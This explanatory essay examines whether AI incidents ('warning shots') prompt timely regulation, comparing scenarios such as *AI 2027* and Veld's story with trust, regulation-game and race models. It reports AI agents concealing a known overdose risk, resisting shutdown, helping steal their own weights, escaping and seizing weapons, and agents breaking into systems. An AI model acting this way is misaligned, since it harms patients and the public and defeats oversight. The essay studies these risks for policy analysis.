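In January 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which people die early in the story. It keeps the dates of *AI 2027* but gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. The companies must compete for customers and investors, so in spring 2027 they publicly release powerful agents that would have stayed internal in *AI 2027*.

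One of these agents, NeuroMorph's Neuro-2, updates the software that dispenses medication in a hospital network. To make the program faster, it removes a safety check that rarely matters. Weeks later, when the system is busy, the software dispenses extra doses that kill four patients in intensive care. NeuroMorph's researchers find from the agent's records that it had identified the risk of an overdose and did not tell the engineers.

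People are already angry about unemployment and suicides, and protests break out in several states. NeuroMorph withdraws the product at once. Congress passes a long-debated bill that requires the leading companies to give their model weights to the Department of Energy for national-security tests. The bill also authorises $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. All this happens by the end of June.

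Veld traces the accident's effects beyond the law, which few scenarios do. After its fatal accident, NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4 to 9 percent and finds better ways to detect deception. Elaris Labs, a competitor that was already careful, uses that research to train a mostly aligned model. OpenBrain, the most dangerous company, did not cause the accident. It devotes 3 percent of its computing power to safety and shows no sign of slowing. The Cruise crash likewise left Waymo much as it was.

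The deaths become important again in October, when the memo about Agent-4 leaks. Veld's commentary explains that deployment has served to "wake up" society, so the government reacts more aggressively than it otherwise would. The president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, and the government later merges most of the American effort into Elaris and devotes 20 percent of its computing power to alignment and control. But Agent-4 has already helped Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. It spreads to other countries, gains control over weapons and bargains for a quarter of outer space, so humanity survives but with less than it might have had.

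The four deaths explain only part of the difference between this story and *AI 2027*. Veld deliberately changed the number of competitors and Agent-4's willingness to resist. He also assumed that alignment is slightly easier and that the American government is somewhat more competent. The government responds well to the accident partly because of that last assumption, so the story can't show that accidents make governments respond well.

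A reader who commented on the story thought its public reaction was far too strong. He thought four deaths in a hospital would be in the news for a day, that it would take about 10,000 deaths to change policy, and that the new policy would probably be bad. The deaths of two teenagers contributed to California's chatbot laws, which is evidence against that number. Veld's legislators already had a bill in progress, as legislators did in Adam Raine's case.

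His timetable for Congress is harder to accept. The real Congress had passed no AI safety law more than four months after OpenAI's admission. The story also makes the cause of the deaths unusually easy to establish. A hospital would first have to notice that the deaths had a common cause and then trace them to an update made weeks earlier. NeuroMorph's own researchers find damning evidence and the news gets out almost immediately, whereas OpenAI contested the Raines' claims in court. If a year of litigation had separated the accident from the finding, the accident could not have prepared anyone for what happens in October.

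Kokotajlo himself thought the later part of the story, with its international crisis and treaty, moved a bit too fast and ended a bit too well. He took it seriously anyway because players in the group's tabletop exercises often produce something similar. Unlike a lone author, the people who run an exercise can be surprised by what happens in it. But players know the game is about dangerous AI, and they don't have to win an election or defend a budget afterwards, so they may be more willing to sign a treaty than the officials they play.

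### Does backlash arrive in time?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that progress can accelerate as it does in *AI 2027*. He argues that AI progress is *homeostatic*, meaning that its own success slows it down, in three ways:

- quick-moving start-ups turn into slower suppliers of services to big companies;
- customers use up computing power that would otherwise go into research;
- society turns against the technology as it spreads.

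Each of these effects is a balancing loop that depends on wide deployment. More capable AI leads to more use, which leads to something that holds back the next advance. Unlike a rule on safety tests, these effects slow the work without necessarily making it safer. A company short of computing power might cut its alignment research first.

*AI 2027* accepts that the effects are real and important, but in its scenario the decisive work happens out of public view, before most people use anything much better than what they already have. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 to itself, so customers don't complain about them or voters lose jobs to them.

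Leicht had anticipated this answer. He argues that companies need ever more money, chips and electricity, and that investors and governments will not keep supplying them based on predictions. They will want working products, and those products will cause the backlash. The authors reply that the acceleration lasts only about a year and that private demonstrations can keep investors interested for that long. They cite Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that investors valued at $30 billion although it had never made a product.

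That example is weaker than it looks, because even the fictional company in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain, depends heavily on customers until the acceleration begins. It spends $40 billion on computing in 2026 and earns $35 billion in revenue. Veld's story also moves towards Leicht's view, since its executives release powerful agents to fund further expansion. Still, if the acceleration takes only a year, a company that already has its data centres might get through it on savings and promises.

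The disagreement comes down to two lengths of time. Let *T* be the time from the first wide release of a very capable system to the point where public action can no longer change the outcome, and let *D* be the delay between that release and an effective restriction. Backlash can help only if

D < T

In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in July 2027, and AI 2027 describes December as probably the last month in which humans could have kept control. That makes *T* about five months. California suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash, and X restricted Grok 16 days after it introduced the editing feature, but the EU's ban took 210 days to enter into force, which is longer than *T*. These cases suggest that officials who could already suspend a permit or amend a contract might act in time, but a legislature starting on a new law almost certainly would not. If Leicht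 is right that companies must sell powerful systems for years before they can afford the decisive step, *T* is much longer and ordinary laws could pass in time.

The data-centre votes of November 2026 lend some support to Leicht. Local opposition to data centres restricts a resource that AI research needs, regardless of what companies keep secret. But it affects data centres that companies have not yet built, so it would do little to slow an acceleration that runs on existing ones.

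*An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, by Yitzi, describes a scenario in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest slow the growth of computing power and postpone the acceleration of AI development to the next decade. In this scenario, development can slow without AI itself causing any harm. The *AI 2027* team agreed that this could happen and said that such shocks are part of why their median date was later than 2027.

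### A plan that does not wait for a disaster

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project moved from prediction to advice with *AI 2040: Plan A*, by six authors including Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen. It recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. It argues that people cannot prevent superintelligence altogether but can slow it down until the world is ready. According to Axios, the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open about their work, and spread power among more companies and countries.

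Axios reported on the plan on 9 July, two days before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, so the attack can't have inspired it. In Kingdon's terms, the group had put forward a proposal just before a problem arrived. Under the plan, governments would act to prepare, whereas in the group's earlier stories they act because a memo has leaked or patients have died.

That avoids relying on warnings, which may come too late or, as in the race ending, stop coming. But it also removes the event that would make a reluctant government act. The two measures besides the slowdown address risks that appear in the group's own fiction. With more openness, the public would have learned about Agent-2 nine months before anyone leaked a memo about Agent-4, and more companies would have made it harder for one committee to decide for everyone. But Veld's story suggests that more competitors also means more pressure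 to release products early, and a slowdown is harder to verify among many companies than among few.

| Scenario | Trigger | Delay | Response | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | leaked memo about Agent-4 | about a month from memo to leak, then weeks | joint committee, quick fixes, work continues | rises while visible warnings disappear |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | the same leak | the same | Agent-4 shut down, readable models, computing power pooled | falls sharply; superintelligence about four months later |
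| Veld's scenario | four hospital deaths, later a leaked memo | weeks from the deaths to a federal law | product withdrawn, government tests, more safety research | falls in part; Agent-4 still escapes |
| Yitzi's scenario | market crash, Taiwan conflict and protests | several years of slower progress | less growth in computing power | postponed; safer only if people use the time |
| *AI 2040* | a decision by governments to prepare | none needed after an incident | slower research, more openness, power spread more widely | meant to fall before superintelligence arrives |

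## Equation models of trust, controversy and regulation

In an equation model, unlike in a written scenario, the author sets one rule for how people react and applies it at every step. Anyone can then change a number, rerun the model and see whether the result depended on that number. Two recent models each cover a different part of the loop between AI incidents and the response to them. One includes public trust and controversy but no government, and the other includes users, developers and regulators but no incidents.

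### How trust and controversy affect each other

Governments use AI to help decide who gets welfare or medical care, and a scandal over one such system can damage trust in the others. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) combines two older tools to model whether that trust recovers. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model of opinion, people move towards the views of those they listen to but are also pulled back towards their initial views. In a Hawkes process, which researchers have used to describe how information spreads online, each event makes further events more likely for a while.

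The rule for trust is

T(t+1) = A·W·T(t) + (I − A)·T₁ + B·S(t)

and the rule for controversy is

S(t+1) = μ + Σ γ^(t−i) · [α·T(i) + β·S(i)]

where the sum runs over all periods from i = 0 to i = t.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T(t) | each person's trust in the AI systems that governments use, between 0 and 2 |
| S(t) | how much controversy each person perceives |
| W | who listens to whom, and how much |
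| A | how open each person is to other people's views, between 0 and 1 |
| I | the identity matrix, so I − A is how closely each person sticks to their first view |
| T₁ | each person's initial trust |
| B | how each person's trust reacts to controversy |
| μ | the controversy that arises in any case |
| α | how strongly trust feeds later controversy |
| β | how strongly controversy feeds later controversy |
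| γ | the share of past controversy that people still remember one period later |

Lai and colleagues make every entry in B negative, because controversy erodes trust.

OpenAI's admission in July 2026 led Anthropic to find and disclose break-ins of its own, so one controversy produced another, as a positive β implies. If the public loses interest quickly, as Downs expected, γ is low. But S measures perceived controversy, not harm, so the model can't show whether AI becomes safer.

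### A one-person example

The model is easier to follow with only one person in it. W then disappears, and a single number, the memory *h*, can replace the long sum. Controversy is S = μ + h, and the two rules become

next trust = a × trust + b × memory + a constant

next memory = α × trust + (γ + β) × memory + a constant

The constants determine the level at which trust and memory come to rest. What happens to a departure from that level depends only on the four other numbers, which form a matrix:

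J = [[a, b], [α, γ + β]]

Each step multiplies the departure by J. A matrix has *eigenvalues*, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain combinations of the quantities it acts on. The *spectral radius*, written ρ(J), is the size of the largest one. A shock fades if

ρ(J) < 1

and a shock generally grows if ρ(J) is above 1. With many people the matrix is larger, but the condition is the same.

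The following numbers are illustrative and describe no real public. Let a = 0.6, b = −0.2, α = 0.3 and γ = 0.5. The eigenvalues λ solve

λ² − (a + γ + β)·λ + a·(γ + β) − α·b = 0

If β = 0.3, the equation is λ² − 1.4λ + 0.54 = 0. Its solutions are complex numbers of size √0.54, or about 0.73, so the shock shrinks and swings slightly past the resting level. If β = 0.7, the equation is λ² − 1.8λ + 0.78 = 0, and the larger solution is about 1.07, so the shock grows by about 7 percent per step in the long run.

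The next table starts with a sudden controversy of size 1 and gives the departure from the resting level at each step.

| Step | Trust, β = 0.3 | Controversy, β = 0.3 | Trust, β = 0.7 | Controversy, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | −0.28 | 0.58 | −0.36 | 1.38 |
| 5 | −0.19 | 0.10 | −0.70 | 1.87 |
| 10 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −1.15 | 2.75 |

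After one step, trust has fallen by the same amount in both cases, so a pollster measuring it then could not tell a passing scandal from the start of a collapse. The difference appears only in later surveys, which is another reason to question the same people more than once after an incident.

### Why the level of trust drops out

Initial trust, T₁, affects only the constants, so it determines the level at which trust settles but not whether trust returns to that level. Lai and colleagues conclude that a system the public trusts highly can be fragile, and that a distrustful public can be stable, meaning that each scandal leaves its trust as low as before. They present this as an implication of the model that nobody has yet tested on real data.

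The conclusion depends heavily on the form of the equations. Both rules are linear, meaning that they add up fixed multiples of trust and controversy, and in any linear model the starting level does not affect stability. If people who trusted a system felt more betrayed when it failed, b would become more negative as trust rose, and the level of trust would affect stability. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that real trust probably has limits and tipping points that a linear model misses.

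Linearity also explains why the size of a shock doesn't affect whether its effect fades or grows. A scandal ten times as large causes ten times the departure, which then changes at the same rate. Only a change in the parameters can make a stable system unstable. In the one-person example, the boundary between stable and unstable is at β = 0.65.

That leaves no way to represent a warning shot that works. In a stable system with fixed parameters, trust and controversy eventually return to their earlier levels, as if the incident had never happened. In an unstable one, they move away from those levels without limit. Trust in the right-hand example, starting from a resting level of 1, would fall below zero, the bottom of its scale, by the ninth step. To represent California's two chatbot laws, the modeller would have to change β or some other parameter from outside the model, so the laws would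 be exogenous even though the controversy was not.

Lai and colleagues also compared three social networks of ten people each: one with random links, one divided into two echo chambers and one centred on a single influential person. All three networks recovered from a burst of controversy added halfway through. They also became unstable at nearly the same value of β, about 0.50. But the echo chambers kept average trust in the two groups about 0.11 apart, compared with 0.01 under random links.

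This agreement between the networks depends on the chosen values. In those runs, the magnitude of α times b never exceeds 0.0025, compared with 0.06 in the one-person example. Trust therefore has almost no influence on controversy, and the system becomes unstable roughly where γ + β passes 1, whatever the network looks like. Lai and colleagues prove that the network has little effect when memory dominates like this, but caution that it can matter a great deal otherwise.

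### Does more trust cause more controversy?

The model's strangest assumption is that α is zero or positive, which means that higher trust either increases controversy in the next period or has no effect on it. Most people would expect higher trust to reduce controversy. A public that already distrusts AI companies seems more likely to turn a small fault into a scandal.

Lai and colleagues defend the assumption partly by convention, since a Hawkes process normally excludes negative influences because these could push the rate of events below zero. They also interpret α as attention. People who expect a machine to be nearly perfect react especially strongly when it fails, and the social amplification of risk can spread that reaction. They call the sign a modelling choice, not an empirical finding, and concede that it mixes trust with attention.

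If trusting people react more strongly to failures, as the argument about disappointed expectations holds, then trust should multiply the effect of a failure. The model instead adds α·T to controversy in every period, even when nothing has gone wrong. A better argument is that people use the AI systems they trust, and more use gives those systems more chances to fail in public. Lai and colleagues test a version of this in which the baseline μ rises with trust. This lowers the spectral radius from 0.900 to 0.898, making the model very slightly more stable.

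The loop between controversy and trust explains this odd result. Controversy lowers trust, and with a positive α, lower trust reduces later controversy. This balancing loop helps the system recover in the one-person example. Any runaway growth comes from controversy generating more controversy. If α were negative, the loop would be reinforcing, because lower trust would increase controversy, which would lower trust further.

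The sign of α can determine whether a shock shrinks or grows. In the one-person example, changing only α from 0.3 to −0.3 moves the boundary between the two outcomes from β = 0.65 to β = 0.35. At β = 0.4, a shock shrinks with α = 0.3 (ρ = 0.77) but grows with α = −0.3 (ρ = 1.04).

Lai and colleagues prove that measuring distrust instead of trust makes no difference, because the signs of α and B then both flip. This doesn't resolve the dispute, which is about changing the sign of α alone. More use and more suspicion may well both operate, perhaps at different speeds, and only data could show which is stronger.

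### A game between users, developers and regulators

*Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) includes a government, which the trust model lacks. It uses *evolutionary game theory*, in which large populations choose between strategies and those with higher payoffs spread, as if people copied their more successful neighbours. Users either adopt AI or stay away. Developers build either safe AI, which costs more, or unsafe AI. Regulators either enforce the rules, also at a cost, or do nothing.

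The next table gives the payoffs when a user adopts the product, using illustrative values from the paper.

| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| safe | does nothing | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| unsafe | enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 5 |
| unsafe | does nothing | 4ε | 4 | 4 |

Developers and regulators each gain 4 from adoption, which for a regulator might mean tax revenue or a larger budget. Safety costs a developer 0.5, and enforcement costs a regulator 0.5. If an enforcing regulator catches an unsafe developer, the developer pays a penalty of 1.5 and the regulator earns a net reward of 1.5. Unsafe AI gives users a share ε of the normal benefit, where ε is negative if unsafe AI leaves them worse off than no AI. If a user doesn't adopt AI, the user gets nothing, and developers and regulators gain nothing from adoption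 but still bear any safety or enforcement costs.

Without the reward for catching offenders, regulators always get a higher payoff from doing nothing, so enforcement dies out and developers stop spending on safety. Users still adopt AI if ε is positive and abandon it if ε is negative. Creating a regulator therefore has no effect in this game unless it also has an incentive to enforce.

With the reward, three equations describe the game. Let x be the share of users who adopt AI, y the share of developers who make it safe, and z the share of regulators who enforce:

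dx/dt = x(1 − x) · 4 · [y + ε(1 − y)]

dy/dt = y(1 − y) · (1.5·x·z − 0.5)

dz/dt = z(1 − z) · [1.5·x·(1 − y) − 0.5]

The left side of each equation is the rate at which the share changes. The last bracket on the right compares the two strategies' payoffs, so the share grows when that bracket is positive.

### How safety undoes itself

Suppose that all users adopt AI, so x = 1. Safety then spreads among developers if more than a third of regulators enforce, and enforcement spreads if more than a third of developers are unsafe. These two thresholds produce a cycle:

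1. Many developers are unsafe, so regulators profit from catching them and enforcement spreads.
2. Once more than a third of regulators enforce, the expected penalty exceeds the cost of safety and developers become safer.
3. Once more than two thirds of developers are safe, there are too few offenders to pay for enforcement, and regulators give up.
4. Once fewer than a third of regulators enforce, unsafe development pays again.

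*Trust AI Regulation?* describes this as a stable limit cycle, which would mean that nearby starting points all lead to the same swings. With x = 1 the equations do something slightly different. They keep the quantity

y²(1 − y) · z(1 − z)²

constant, so every starting point has its own closed loop. If half of developers are safe and half of regulators enforce at the start, the safe share swings between about 43 and 86 percent and the enforcing share between about 14 and 57 percent. A start closer to the thresholds gives smaller swings. The incentives determine the centre of the cycle, but history determines its size.

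The starting mix of strategies can decide whether a market survives. When ε = −0.5, a cycle develops if half of users, developers and regulators start with the cooperative strategy. If only a tenth of each do, unsafe early products drive users away from AI before developers have a reason to make it safer, so there is no market left to regulate.

Real regulation doesn't lapse this easily. Peters and Hogwood found that US government activity in a field was higher on average after public concern peaked than before, and legislators rarely repeal a safety law because it has worked. The cycle more plausibly describes effort within an agency, such as how many inspections it carries out. American regulators did loosen the crash-reporting order for self-driving cars in June 2025, when Waymo already had a good safety record, but the timing alone doesn't show that good behaviour led to the looser rule.

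The game is also an awkward fit for frontier AI because its equations assume infinitely many developers and regulators. Even the paper's simulations use 100 of each, whereas only a few companies train the most capable models and one agency may regulate all of them. A single agency can't adopt a better strategy by copying other regulators, though it could adjust its effort for similar reasons.

### Users who watch the regulator

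In *Trust AI Regulation?*, the cycle can end if users learn whether a regulator does its job and adopt AI only if it does. A regulator that stops enforcing then loses the benefit it gets from adoption, even when every developer is safe. With a benefit of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, the regulator does better by enforcing as long as more than an eighth of users behave this way. Safe development and enforcement can then persist together.

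This remedy fails if enforcement is expensive. At a cost of 5, a regulator loses money even if every user is watching, and many users go without AI that would have benefited them. The journal version, *Trust AI Regulation?* (2026), keeps the condition that regulation must not cost too much. That condition is hard to meet because evaluating a frontier model takes scarce experts and a lot of computing power.

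Users also have to find out what regulators do. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds journalists and other commentators as a fourth population. Commentators can pay to investigate either developers or regulators, or they can guess for free. They gain reputation from a correct recommendation and lose it from a wrong one, so what they report depends on their incentives. A developer they expose loses the users who follow their advice.

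Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, remove the government altogether. Users can pay for a careful news outlet that judges a developer correctly with probability *q*, or follow a free one that is right half the time. If every user follows the careful outlet, safety pays for a developer when

(2q − 1) × benefit from adoption > cost of safety

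With a benefit of 4 and a cost of 0.5, the outlet must be right more than 56 percent of the time. This seemingly low threshold assumes that people keep paying for the news. Once all developers are safe, a user who trusts everyone does better than one who pays for an outlet that sometimes wrongly warns against a good product. Readers, rather than the regulator, then have an incentive to stop monitoring developers, and unsafe development can become profitable again.

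Checking can also lapse within a single relationship. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated dealings between a user and a developer and defines trust as checking less often. It finds that the burden of checking is a key parameter, and that companies can shift growing risks onto users unless this burden is low. It was probably very high for the users in the suicide cases, who could hardly have checked how a chatbot would behave after months of conversation.

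In all the media versions, bad press hurts developers by driving away users. The Grok scandal worked differently, because X restricted the image tool only days after announcing record engagement. If users weren't leaving, the pressure must have come from elsewhere, such as the governments threatening action. A model in which media coverage affects only users would leave out this pressure.

### The missing incident

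Correia da Fonseca and colleagues open with an incident from May 2024, when a new Google search feature suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. A post about it went viral, and Google changed the feature after the backlash. The paper's equations don't include such events. In the model, journalists discover what kind of developer they are dealing with whether or not anything has gone wrong, and users learn this from the journalists.

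The regulation game also leaves out individual incidents. Unsafe development lowers users' average payoff smoothly, so no particular death or break-in reaches the news. No legislature has to pass a law, and the only delay is the time a better strategy takes to spread. The game can represent a regulator that is always slightly too late, but it can't represent a response to a specific incident, such as a governor signing a bill 48 days after a family sues.

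*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews models of this kind and says that existing ones leave out the social context of AI development. It lists how scandals change developers' incentives as one of the questions for future research.

In principle, the two models would be easy to join. A regulator's reward for catching offenders could rise with controversy, because politicians praise enforcement more after a scandal. Suppose that all users adopt AI and 80 percent of developers are safe. At the usual reward of 1.5, regulators are giving up on enforcement, because the expected reward is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 and enforcement costs 0.5. A scandal that raised the reward above 2.5 would make enforcement worthwhile again for as long as the controversy lasted. Regulation would then follow public attention as well as the share of unsafe developers. Joining the models would require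 estimating another parameter.

### Public concern as a stock

System dynamics is better suited to modelling the whole chain from incident to rule. It describes a problem as *stocks*, which are quantities that accumulate, and *flows*, which increase or reduce them. Public concern could be one stock, increased by incidents and reduced by forgetting, and pending bills could be another. Delays are easy to include, because a bill can stay in its stock for months before it becomes law. However, there doesn't yet seem to be a system dynamics model of AI with a named author and a documented source for its parameters.

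The simplest rule for a stock of concern C would be

next C = C + k × incidents − C/τ

where *k* is the concern that one incident adds and τ is roughly how many periods it lasts. Even this rule is hard to fit to a well-documented case. Fear of self-driving cars among American drivers rose by ten points around the Tempe crash, and eight of those points were left a year later. If the level just before the crash was the resting level, concern takes about three years to halve.

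But fear had been even higher in early 2017. If that was the normal level, fear after the crash was not above normal, and there was no excess to decay. The series that Abraham and colleagues built from news-based incident records, by contrast, returned to its usual level within six to twelve months. The two series may measure different things, with reporters moving on while drivers stay afraid. A modeler using a single stock of concern would have to choose between them, and the forecast of how long a policy window stays open would depend heavily on that choice.

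### Parameters without data

Lai and colleagues have not yet calibrated their parameters, and they say these must be fitted to repeated surveys or social-media data before any prediction. The values in the regulation game are also only examples. Neither model defines the length of a time step, which matters most for judging whether a response arrives in time. Small swings in the regulation game take about 19 units of time with the values above, which could mean 19 weeks or 19 years.

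β would be particularly difficult to fit. Reported incidents might rise after a famous case because one failure led to others, or only because more people were looking for them. Distinguishing these causes would require figures on use and reporting, which Abraham and colleagues warn that incident databases lack.

The error also matters most near the threshold between shocks that fade and shocks that grow, where an answer would be most valuable. In the one-person example, a shock fades at β = 0.64 and grows at β = 0.66, so an estimate of β good enough for most purposes in social science would not show whether a society would recover.

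Balabanova and colleagues answer that clear data on the effects of regulation do not exist yet, and that AI may have changed by the time they do. That is a fair reason to build models, provided readers use them to examine arguments and not to make forecasts. In the regulation game, giving an agency powers is not enough if it gains nothing from using them. That conclusion holds whether the reward is 1.5 or 3, but claims about when enforcement will lapse, or how many developers will be safe, depend on such numbers.

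Some researchers have begun to use language models as the players in these games. Balabanova and colleagues assigned the four roles in their game to copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o and, in separate runs, to Mistral Large. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) does something similar with users, developers and regulators. These experiments can show that a game is unclear or that its result depends on how the roles are described. They can't supply the missing parameters, because a language model playing a worried voter was trained on accounts of public reactions but has no vote, job or child at risk. Lai and colleagues likewise would use the simulated people in their own model only to generate hypotheses, which they would then test on the people a real system affects.

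## Models of racing and of learning from harm

A developer that has just seen an AI system do serious harm may want to slow down but continue anyway because it fears a competitor will otherwise get ahead. The equation models of trust and regulation leave out this fear. Some economists model it as a race for a prize in which a disaster would hurt everyone. Others ignore the rivalry and work out how fast a society should adopt a technology whose harms it does not yet know.

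### Why a costlier disaster may not slow a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals that are close to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Whoever deploys it first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

follower: S·π·V − (1 − π)·D

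V is the value of the prize, π is the probability that the system is safe, S is the follower's share of the prize, and I is the leader's investment. D is what a disaster costs each of them. A developer prefers to lead if the leader's payoff is higher, and the difference between the two is

(1 − 2S)·π·V − I

D drops out because staying behind doesn't protect the follower from the ruin an unsafe system would cause. The size of that ruin is therefore no reason to stay behind. Tan calls this the *cancellation effect*.

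In a simplified version with invented numbers, the prize is 100, the follower gets nothing, the investment costs nothing, and whoever leads has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. If each side loses 500 in a disaster, leading is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, and following is worth −0.1 × 500 = −50.

| Simplified race | Disaster costs 500 | Disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from leading | 40 | −10 |
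| Payoff from following | −50 | −100 |
| Advantage of leading | 90 | 90 |
| Advantage if the rival's chance of disaster is 20% | 140 | 190 |
| Advantage if whoever causes the disaster also pays 900 | 0 | 0 |

When a disaster causes a loss of 1,000, the leader expects to lose 10 but leads anyway, because it would lose 100 by following. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which developers deploy at an expected loss. This region widens as D grows.

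Suppose a warning shot convinces both developers that the harm from a disaster would be 1,000 instead of 500. Both would worry more, but the advantage of leading would still be 90. One of Tan's examples is an AI that cuts off power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid. He predicts that this would not slow the race by itself.

The warning shot could even speed the race up. If a developer believes that its rival has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, following becomes more dangerous than leading, and the advantage of leading rises to 140, or 190 after the warning shot. Tan reads public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as versions of this argument, in which each developer justifies its speed by claiming to be more careful than its rivals. All of them can believe this, even though at most one can be right.

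For the same reason, it matters whose system caused the incident. If a developer concluded that its own chance of disaster was 20 percent and its rival's only 10, its advantage from leading would fall from 30 before the warning shot to −20 after it, so it would let the rival go first. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed break-ins by their agents in July 2026, which weakened any claim by either company to be safer than the other.

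The cancellation also applies only to the harm from a disaster, not to its probability. The leader collects the prize only if its system is safe, so a higher probability of disaster makes leading less attractive. If an incident raised both developers' estimates of that probability from 10 to 30 percent, the advantage of leading would fall from 90 to 70. That would not stop this race, but it would stop one in which leading required an investment of 80. Developers probably learned more from the break-ins about how likely a loss of control is than about how much harm it would do.

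### Liability and shared prizes

A penalty that only one side pays does not cancel out. If whoever causes the disaster must pay an extra 900, the leader expects to pay 0.1 × 900 = 90, which removes its whole advantage.

Tan's general rule is that the liability should equal 2D. Each developer loses D in a disaster, so a planner who cared about both would count a loss of 2D. With D at 500, the planner would weigh an expected prize of 90 against expected losses of 100 and decide not to deploy. A liability of 1,000 leads the developer to the same decision, since its advantage falls to −10.

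Mistrust makes liability less effective. A developer that puts its rival's chance of disaster at 20 percent would give up the lead only if it faced a liability of at least 1,400, or 1,900 after the warning shot.

No company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and the courts might not survive to enforce payment. Tan therefore suggests that developers put down a deposit and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. In his equation, however, developers pay the liability only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If they were certain to forfeit the deposit for deploying without a certificate, a much smaller deposit would be enough, 90 instead of 900 in the simplified race. This makes the proposal more practical than it appears under the 2D rule, provided the certifier can tell whether a system is safe before issuing the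 certificate.

Actual penalties have been far smaller. The fines against Cruise were a tiny fraction of what GM had spent on the company. The suspension of its permits cost Cruise much more than the fines. Its rival Waymo did not share that cost, so in the model's terms the suspension was a large private liability.

Governments could also reduce the prize for coming first. Under a *windfall clause*, an AI company agrees in advance to share exceptional profits. If the follower received 30 of the 100, the advantage of leading would fall from 90 to 36, and an equal split would eliminate it. Companies could sign such a contract, but two governments that fear each other's armies would find it harder to share military superiority.

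Tan accepts that a warning shot could work if it were severe enough to lead to liability or prize-sharing. His equations do not include a government, so they cannot show how likely that is. The chatbot cases suggest that harm can lead to liability on a small scale, since California gave families a right to sue after a teenager's death.

### Three assumptions behind the cancellation

The losses from a disaster may be unequal. If the follower bore only a fifth of the leader's loss, the advantage of leading would fall from 50 when D is 500 to 10 when D is 1,000, so the warning shot would slow the race. In most incidents so far, the company at fault has lost far more than its competitors. The assumption of equal losses fits a global catastrophe better than it fits the smaller incidents that might warn of one. A company may therefore become more careful about ordinary accidents without changing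 its plans for AGI.

The loser of a race may also do quite well. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a safe winner a payoff of 1 and a safe loser 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In Tan's race for AGI, W is close to 1. With W = 0.2, the follower in the simplified race would receive 80 if all went well, and leading would be better by only 18.

That model also makes the outcome of the race uncertain. Between two equal players, a player that races while the other pauses wins with probability

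1 / (1 + e^(−B)), where B = (1 − s)/σ

Here s is how much safety the racing player keeps, which the paper sets at 0.85, and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. Racing raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent if σ is 0.1, but only to 54 percent if σ is 1. The paper argues that when racing gains so little, a country may prefer a moratorium out of self-interest.

Tan's most important assumption is that the risk is fixed, meaning that if one developer holds back, the other will deploy at the same risk. But if the rival would hold back too, nobody deploys and waiting is worth 0. Leading is then worth 40 before the warning shot and −10 after it, so the warning shot does change the decision, from leading to waiting. A 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon likewise finds that cooperation can be stable when the harm from a disaster would exceed the first mover's gain. Tan answers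 that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas the developers in his model are already accelerating. The disagreement is therefore largely about what each developer expects the other to do.

### When a pause lowers the risk

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any moment, from a full pause to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate in the background. A disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm has gone beyond what safety knowledge can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The leading firm can therefore lower the danger by pausing, even if its rival keeps working to catch up.

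The result depends on how high the risk is. The economists look for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing alone:

- at low risk, both firms race;
- at intermediate risk, racing is an equilibrium, but so is *pacing*, in which the leader waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up;
- at high risk, pacing is still an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not.

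Part of the reasoning comes down to one inequality. Two firms that start level, at the limit of what is safe, earn more by pacing together than by racing together if

λ > (1 − g)·(α − β)

λ is the effective disaster rate when both race, g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' maximum speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. With illustrative values of g = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, pacing together pays more once the rate exceeds 0.1 a year. This condition alone does not stop a firm from racing, because it might do better still by racing while the other paces.

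A warning shot could end the race in this model if it showed that the risk was high rather than low. A smaller increase in perceived risk could leave both firms racing. At intermediate risk, each firm's choice depends largely on what it expects the other to do, so a shocking event that both witness might move them from racing to pacing. Fudenberg and Koh do not model such a switch.

They also find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If competitors see a firm's progress only after a delay, the firm can build a larger lead before they respond, so breaking an agreement becomes more tempting. For example, a competitor that watched only OpenAI's products could not have seen the unreleased model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

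### One laboratory's restraint

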